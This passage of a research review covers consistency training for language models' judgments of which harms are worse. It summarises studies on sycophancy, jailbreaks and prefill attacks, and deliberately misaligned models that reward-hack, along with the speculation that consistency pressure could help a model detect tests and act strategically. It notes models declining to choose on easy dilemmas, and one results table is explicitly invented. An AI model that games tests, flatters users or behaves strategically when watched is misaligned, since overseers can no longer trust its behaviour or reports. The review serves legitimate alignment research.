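Training the model to match answers stopped far more jailbreaks but made it refuse more harmless requests. For a harm filter, this corresponds to a net shift towards answering "harmful". The model refused too much partly because of how the researchers chose the best training run, and they expect adding harmless examples to the training data to reduce this.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared these methods with two more. They describe every version with one formula,

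$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it, $f_\theta$ is the part of the model's processing or output to match, and $d$ measures the difference. Their new targets are the two main parts of each layer in a transformer, the architecture of most language models. One is attention, which controls how information moves between tokens, and the other is the MLP, which processes each token separately.

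Matching attention worked best against sycophancy. On average across five models, it left 1.9% of the original bias on one test, compared with 19% for matching the MLP, and both did better than matching answers. Matching answers was the only method that worked against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Gautam and colleagues conclude that matching attention or the MLP suits problems caused by text around a question, while matching answers suits problems that develop during a response. Giving a one-word verdict on two harms seems closer to the first case.

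Another experiment tested whether training Gemma 3 27B on one problem helped with others. The frustration score measures, from 0 to 10, how distressed the model's responses sound when a user keeps rejecting them.

| Training | Sycophancy remaining | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, matching the MLP | 4% | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, matching answers | 42% | 51% | 0.81 |
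| Frustration, matching answers | 94% | 87% | 0.54 |

In this model, training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce jailbreaks, although Irpan and colleagues found a large drop in Gemini. Training against frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

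Training on harms could go wrong in a similar way. A model that learns to ignore a story about a foul smell might also start to ignore the fact that a victim had consented. The training data should therefore include details that ought to change the verdict as well as details that shouldn't.

### Penalties for broken rules

Andrews proposes penalties based on theorems. Each penalty is zero exactly when some stable objective could explain all of a model's choices. One of them applies to choices within a budget, such as how to split $100,000 a year of a city's money between preventing fractures and preventing thefts.

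| Year | Cost to prevent a fracture | Cost to prevent a theft | Fractures prevented | Thefts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 20 | 40 |

In year 1, the model could have bought the year 2 combination for $80,000, so its choice reveals a preference for preventing 40 fractures and 20 thefts. In year 2, it could have bought the year 1 combination for $80,000, so its choice reveals the opposite preference. These choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such cycles and which Seror tested with menus. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that budget choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

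To measure the size of the violation, Andrews shrinks the budgets until the contradiction disappears and uses the remaining share as an index. A combination counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a share $e$ of what the model spent. Below $e = 0.8$, neither year's combination counts as affordable in the other year, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The penalty would be zero if the model had prevented 20 fractures and 60 thefts in year 1, and 60 fractures and 20 thefts in year 2. It would also be zero if the model had spent everything on preventing thefts in both years and let every fracture happen.

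The penalty may have little to correct in problems this simple. In an earlier study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on the same index when choosing between two goods. A developer would probably need to use problems with more goods, which Andrews also recommends.

Harms themselves have no prices or budgets. The example gets around this by putting a price on prevention, but a decision about what to prevent depends on cost and numbers as well as severity. For direct verdicts on which of two harms is worse, the developer needs another way to measure the size of a violation. Choice probabilities offer one. If a model draws from a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities around a possible cycle add up to at most 2, so the penalty for harms $x$, $y$ and $z$ could be

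$$\max(0,\; P_{xy} + P_{yz} + P_{zx} - 2).$$

The penalty would be 0.7 for a cycle of three 90% verdicts and zero for a cycle of three 60% verdicts. For up to five harms, applying it in both directions around every group of three would give the kind of guarantee Andrews wants, because the total penalty is zero exactly when some mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. A developer who wants a single ranking would need a stricter penalty.

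Another of Andrews's penalties applies to probabilities, which could help with judgments about requests that someone might misuse. Suppose a model puts the chance of misuse at 30% and the chance of no misuse at 80%. These add up to 110%, so someone who bet equally against both at the model's odds would be guaranteed to gain 5 cents per dollar staked. The penalty is that gain, 0.05.

Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways and calculating the penalty over all the answers, so that it covers inconsistencies caused by rewording. Andrews doesn't report training a model with any of these proposals.

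### Optimising consistency in general

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency across related inputs in general, instead of fixing each failure separately. Ordinary training scores each response by itself, but each verdict in a cycle may be acceptable on its own, so only scoring them together can reveal the problem.

The developer therefore writes a function $\phi$ that looks at a group of inputs and outputs and returns 0 if they fit together and −1 if they don't. The same function can express all three rules for harms:

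| Rule | Related questions | Required answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | the theft or the lie, in two wordings | the same verdict |
| Monotonicity | the theft or a fracture, with a longer recovery in the second question | if the first verdict is that the fracture is worse, so is the second |
| Transitivity | every pair among three harms | no cycle |

One way to use the function is to add it to the ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ and maximise

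$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Another is to discard inconsistent answers when people use the model, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The most common method in earlier work is to sample many answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on those.

Filtering answers this way may do little to improve transitivity, because the model answers each pair in a separate conversation and can't coordinate its verdicts. Suppose the model has an independent 60% chance, on each pair, of following a ranking that puts theft worst, then a lie, then a short fracture. Its verdicts will form a cycle 24% of the time. If the developer removes the cycles and trains the model to match the remaining verdicts, it will judge the theft worse than the fracture 66% of the time, but its rates on the other two pairs will stay at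 60%, so the cycle rate will fall only to about 23%. Training on one repaired ranking, as Liu and colleagues did, gives the model a much clearer target.

Pres and colleagues answer the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty into writing $\phi$ and finding related inputs. They reply that checking whether answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. This is convincing for cycles, which a short program can detect. It is less convincing for rewording, which can accidentally change the meaning, as Terragni's group found. Training on pairs whose meanings differ in this way would teach a model to ignore real differences between harms.

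A second objection is that a model could become consistent in a useless way, such as by calling every pair of harms equally bad or refusing to compare any of them. Pres and colleagues recommend training for helpfulness at the same time or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They don't think models should be perfectly consistent, and they concede that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context, but they leave open when this would happen.

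Some researchers may also doubt that rules designed by people will last, since larger models trained on more data have often made hand-built structure unnecessary. Pres and colleagues reply that their rules apply to a model's behaviour and don't restrict its architecture.

The most speculative objection is about safety. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave strategically. Pres and colleagues take this seriously but argue that a consistent model that describes its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit. Their argument assumes these descriptions are honest, and the researchers acknowledge that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

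### Ladder scores as a reward

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladder tests could supply a reward for training more coherent models, but they leave this to future work. Their strict monotonicity score would be an inefficient reward because it takes 140 answers to score one seven-rung curve, and the result is only a pass or a fail. A developer could instead apply a penalty equal to the size of each fall between neighbouring rungs. The earlier fracture curve, which fell from 60% to 45% between 8 and 10 weeks, would have a penalty of 0.15, and reducing that fall would improve the model's reward even if the curve still failed the strict test.

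A flat curve would get the maximum score under either reward, so a model could learn to ignore healing time. The developer should therefore also reward correct answers when the model compares two rungs directly. Each pair should be presented in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first option gets only half of the comparisons right.

Reasoning at answer time raised the strict monotonicity of all three GPT-5.4 models without extra training. To measure what training adds, the developer should compare the trained and untrained models at the same reasoning setting.

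## Telling real coherence from a trained surface habit

A model that gives every harm the same severity score never contradicts itself, because every pair ties. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, shows why training can lead to this. Suppose a model earns a point whenever its answers to two versions of a question match. It can then earn every available point by giving the same answer to every question, regardless of content.

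A milder version has occurred in practice. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". After training with one method, Gemma 2 2B answered D on 54% of multiple-choice questions that contained no hint. A model that favours D looks resistant to any hint that names another letter. When the researchers allowed for this preference, most of the method's apparent lead on new kinds of hint disappeared.

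*Consistency as Inductive Bias* addresses this problem by rewarding matching answers only when both are correct. For harms, this works only where the right order is beyond dispute, as on a well-built ladder of harms.

### Scoring two changes together

Suppose a driver breaks two pedestrians' arms, and one arm heals in six weeks and the other in ten. The model should judge the ten-week injury worse. The tester then writes two variations of the question. One adds that the accident happened on a Tuesday, which should not change the verdict. The other replaces six weeks with fourteen, which should reverse it.

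The tester needs both a version with irrelevant changes and a version with relevant ones, because a model can pass either test alone by following a trivial rule. It can ignore every irrelevant change by always giving the same answer, and it can respond to every relevant change by switching its verdict whenever the text changes.

Here are invented results for 100 comparisons of this kind, before and after consistency training. Both models judged the original form of all 100 comparisons correctly.

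| | Relevant change reverses the verdict | Relevant change has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change has no effect | 56 before, 50 after | 14 before, 45 after |
| Irrelevant change reverses the verdict | 24 before, 2 after | 6 before, 3 after |

After training, the share of verdicts that survived an irrelevant change rose from 70% to 95%, but the share that responded to a relevant change fell from 80% to 52%. The paired score, which counts only the comparisons where the model got both right (the top left cell), fell from 56% to 50%. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero, and random answers to the altered questions would score about 25%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) applies the same principle to factual questions. It counts a group of nearly identical questions with different answers as a success only if the model answers all of them correctly.

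Libert and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their score for AI agents. Besides stability ($S$), monotonicity ($M$) and decisiveness ($D$), they measure how often an agent acts correctly once extra information has settled the dilemma, for instance when a manager authorises it to stop a chemical leak. If $c$ is the share of correct choices in these settled cases, then $P = 2c - 1$ and the total is

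$$C = \big(S \times M \times D \times \max(0, P)\big)^{1/4}.$$

An agent that never acts gets full marks for $S$, $M$ and $D$. But acting is correct in half of the settled cases, so $c$ is 0.5 and the total is zero.

The formula is lenient towards agents that do only slightly better. If $c$ is 0.55 and the other three parts are perfect, the total is already 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on a scenario about a financial company's data policies, although it chose correctly in only about 72% of the settled cases. It kept giving specific details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues advise against using the score as a training reward for now, because holding a firm preference may be the easiest way to raise it.

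### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They had a language model extract 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program kept the 156 in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, then argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, writing eight arguments each time. The same model compared every pair of its arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If the preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

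The researchers then tested the model on three existing collections of questions. One has 680 dilemmas without a clear answer. Another has 1,391 requests for advice about personal conflicts, each told from both sides. The last has 709 fables, and the model had to state the moral of each. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either to teach the desired behaviour or at random.

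| | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, four chosen examples | Untrained, four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not compared | not compared |

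Training more than halved the order flips but barely changed how often the model sided with the narrator in both versions. Siding with both people in the same quarrel is also inconsistent, so the gain in consistency was only partial. The model also became more willing to accept the premises of a user's question. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the nearest available premise, which is usually the user's.

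The gain depended on the model's role. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, instead of giving its own verdicts, its order flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. The model had learned a style of writing that used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured.

The results with random examples further weaken the case for treating a low flip rate as evidence of coherence. Four examples chosen without regard to the desired behaviour reduced order flips more than training did. Some of that stability may come from the model refusing to choose, which is close to the trivial solution. With random examples, it called 103 of 587 easy dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples and 3 after training.

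The evidence for worse judgment is weaker than the evidence for firmer verdicts. Accuracy on fables fell by only about three percentage points, and finding the moral of a fable is a different skill from judging harm. The tested model also scored its own acceptance of framing. When a larger Gemma model did the scoring, the rate still rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, so the direction of the change is more credible than the exact rates. Two variations of the training, one using synthetic dilemmas and one also rewarding the model's private reasoning, kept the gains in order consistency and made the model about four points more likely to side with both narrators.

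The study used one small model, with a single run of each version, and rewarded the quality of arguments rather than consistent verdicts. It therefore shows that order flips can become less common without better moral judgment, but it doesn't show what direct training on an ordering of harms would do.

### When consistency training makes a fault worse

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods at the UK AI Security Institute on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They gave each model one of four faults:

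- reward hacking, such as writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem
- emergent misalignment, where training on risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects
- sycophancy, where the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- spurious correlation, where the model judges restaurant reviews by an irrelevant word

Two of the methods were the answer matching and activation matching described earlier. In the other five, the model wrote its own new training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or revising a first draft. The researchers measured the fault before and after training.

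| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The reward hacking result depends heavily on the two matching methods, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. Judging from the run counts, the other five methods reduced it only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The increase in sycophancy is more consistent across methods.

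Africa and Mani derive a condition for when selecting answers will make a fault worse. Suppose a method draws several answers to the same prompt, scores them and trains the model on the one with the highest score. Let

$$\eta(s) = \Pr(\text{the answer is misaligned} \mid \text{its score is } s).$$

If $\eta$ rises with the score, the selected answers will be misaligned more often than the model's ordinary answers, and drawing more candidates strengthens the effect. If $\eta$ falls with the score, they will be misaligned less often. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, the method keeps a sycophantic answer unless all three are honest, so $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the training answers will be sycophantic. The share is 12.5% if sycophantic answers always score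 lower, and stays at 50% if the scores are unrelated to sycophancy.

In most of the experiments, $\eta$ varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores, so selection should have had little effect. Yet the models changed a lot, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change came from a shift in the training data. The answers a method produces can differ from the model's usual ones even without selection. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its attempts at a task, in many different ways. Its single most likely answer may well be honest, so training on that answer would reduce cheating without comparing any candidates.

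The source of the answers also mattered more than their quality. Reward hacking fell further when some of them were replaced with answers from the same model before its misaligned training, while answers from a much larger model made the training less effective.

Sycophancy may be an exception to this explanation. It fell by 0.7 points on average when the researchers trained models on their single most likely answers, but rose by 4.2 points when they kept the most confident of three answers and by 7.8 points when the model revised a draft. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to affect sycophancy, although only one method differed significantly from the control. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that take many forms and strengthens faults that take one stable form. The rigid pattern of agreement and praise in the sycophantic answers fits this suggestion.

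The models were artificial, and the increase in sycophancy depended on their starting point, averaging 19.8 points in Llama base models and close to zero in the chatbot versions. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, matching answers and activations had reduced sycophancy because the models usually answered well when the prompt contained no suggestion, so training copied good behaviour. In Africa and Mani's models, the answers used as targets were often already sycophantic.

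If the same pattern holds for harm judgments, consistency training would be most dangerous where a model is reliably wrong. For example, it could entrench a model's tendency to discount harm to foreigners however the question is worded. Africa and Mani recommend fixing stable faults like this before consistency training and testing for safety again afterwards. On a separate test of harmful requests, their models' average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after this training, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful, although other kinds of fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

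### Deep values or surface features?

A model can also learn the right answers by following the wrong feature. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed *Deep Value Benchmark* to test whether a model follows a user's values or the superficial features that accompany them. They showed a model up to 40 choices by one user, in which the same value and feature always appeared together. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The final question swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

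Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%.

A low rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and some users might care more about style. The stronger evidence is that the rate rose only to 33% when Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value. People could easily tell which option expressed which value, but the researchers didn't ask them to infer a user's preference from the examples, so there is no human rate for comparison. The models are from 2025 or earlier and learned from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning might produce different results, and Ashkinaze and colleagues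 leave that to future work.

The same design would work for training on harms. In most of the ladders described so far, the worse harm has the larger number: more weeks in plaster, more victims or a higher risk. A model trained on them could learn to pick the larger number without considering the harm. The tester should therefore include ladders where a larger number is better, such as a 40% and a 90% chance of full recovery. A model that has learned only the shortcut will call the 90% chance worse.

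### Rules the training left out

A developer who has trained a model to order harms can look for surface habits in six places, starting with rules left out of training. For instance, the developer could train the model on rewording and ladders, then check for cycles among close harms. If the model had learned only a surface habit, it would do better on the trained rules but produce cycles as often as before.

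Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalise like instruction training, which teaches models to follow instructions even in formats they never saw during training. Tests on other tasks have mostly been discouraging. Liu and colleagues could not improve answers to negated questions without training on them. Gupta and colleagues trained models to resist a hint that always came before the question, but the effect was weaker on five other kinds of misleading cue. When the original hint came at the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its influence.

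### New harms

To check whether a model has memorised a severity list, a developer could leave a whole category of harm, such as invasions of privacy, out of training and then test the model on it. Leaving out individual pairs isn't enough, because the model could work out the missing verdicts from the others. If the model had memorised a list, its verdicts would be coherent on injuries and theft but would show frequent cycles and reversals among privacy harms.

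De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the drop in order flips extended to dilemmas from a different source, so at least one kind of consistency can carry over. But coherence on one subject is poor evidence of coherence on another. Libert and colleagues tested models without this kind of training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the financial company's data policies. Nobody appears to have run this check on an ordering of harms.

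### Free text and actions

A model with a surface habit might rank a lasting fracture as worse than a theft when it has to answer A or B, but then write an essay that treats the theft as worse. When it controls a tool, it might put a patient at risk of a lasting injury to prevent a small theft. The developer should present the same harms in all three forms, in words that don't appear in the training prompts, and compare the model's choices.

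Even short answers can depend on the method. Gupta and colleagues found that for up to a fifth of prompts, the answer implied by the first token disagreed with the answer the model then wrote. Jaipersaud and Creager found that a model can also choose harm more often in a tool call than in a sentence. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues partly tested free text, using advice questions, but didn't test actions. On those questions, the trained model was more direct but no less likely to side with both narrators.

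### Pressure from the user

A model can resist pressure simply by being stubborn. After it judges the theft worse than a fracture, one user might reply, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", which gives it no reason to change its verdict. Another might provide a medical report showing that the arm will never regain full use, which might be a good reason. A model with only a surface habit of resisting pressure would ignore both replies.

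In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran this pair of tests on factual questions. They trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, using four datasets. The training reduced unjustified changes of mind in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less likely to correct a mistake when given evidence. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

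Sycophancy and useful changes of mind seem closely linked. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the two across open-weight models and simple attempts to reduce sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues also found that consistency training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. That result is less worrying, because a bare hint gives the model little evidence of whether it is correct.

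Users can also turn a verdict against themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that narrators who defended their own behaviour often got more of the blame. A tester who measures only agreement with the user would miss this.

### Other languages

Asking the same questions in another language helps separate a judgment about harms from a habit tied to English phrases. If a model trained in English ranks the lie above the theft in English and below it in Spanish, the training may have attached the verdict to particular words. A cycle that appears only in Spanish would be further evidence of this. Fluent speakers should first check that the translations describe the same harms, and the tester should measure the noise floor separately in each language, because a model may answer less consistently in its weaker languages.

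De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used only dilemmas in English, so it seems no one has yet run this check on models trained to be more consistent in their moral judgments.

### Inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can examine whether training changed how the model reaches a verdict or only weakened a bad influence. Gupta and colleagues did this for hints, having already identified a few heads, the separate units of a layer's attention, that carry a hint's influence to the answer. In the trained models, they replaced these heads' activations with the values from the same question without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, compared with at most 12% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. So consistency training had reduced the influence of hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

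That suggests the old errors could return when a prompt strongly activates the mechanism. It doesn't prove the improvement was superficial, since a model with sound judgment might keep the mechanism for hints that deserve attention.

For harms, the developer would look for components that respond to severity and check whether they affect the verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem for moral judgments in general. It compares 73 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one about lying to save innocent lives and one about lying to save face. It also uses pairs about etiquette, taste and other nonmoral standards that end with the same words, "is morally". A component that responds just as strongly to the nonmoral pairs is probably detecting the word "morally" rather than moral content.

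Only 64% of the moral pairs have the same number of tokens in both versions, which makes it harder to match activations position by position. Harm ladders could provide pairs that are easier to match, because "six weeks" and "nine weeks" differ by one short word. The developer could copy the activations for nine weeks into the six-week question and see whether the model judges the injury worse. If this has no more effect than copying activations from a version where only the weekday differs, the verdict probably depends on something other than how long the injury lasts.
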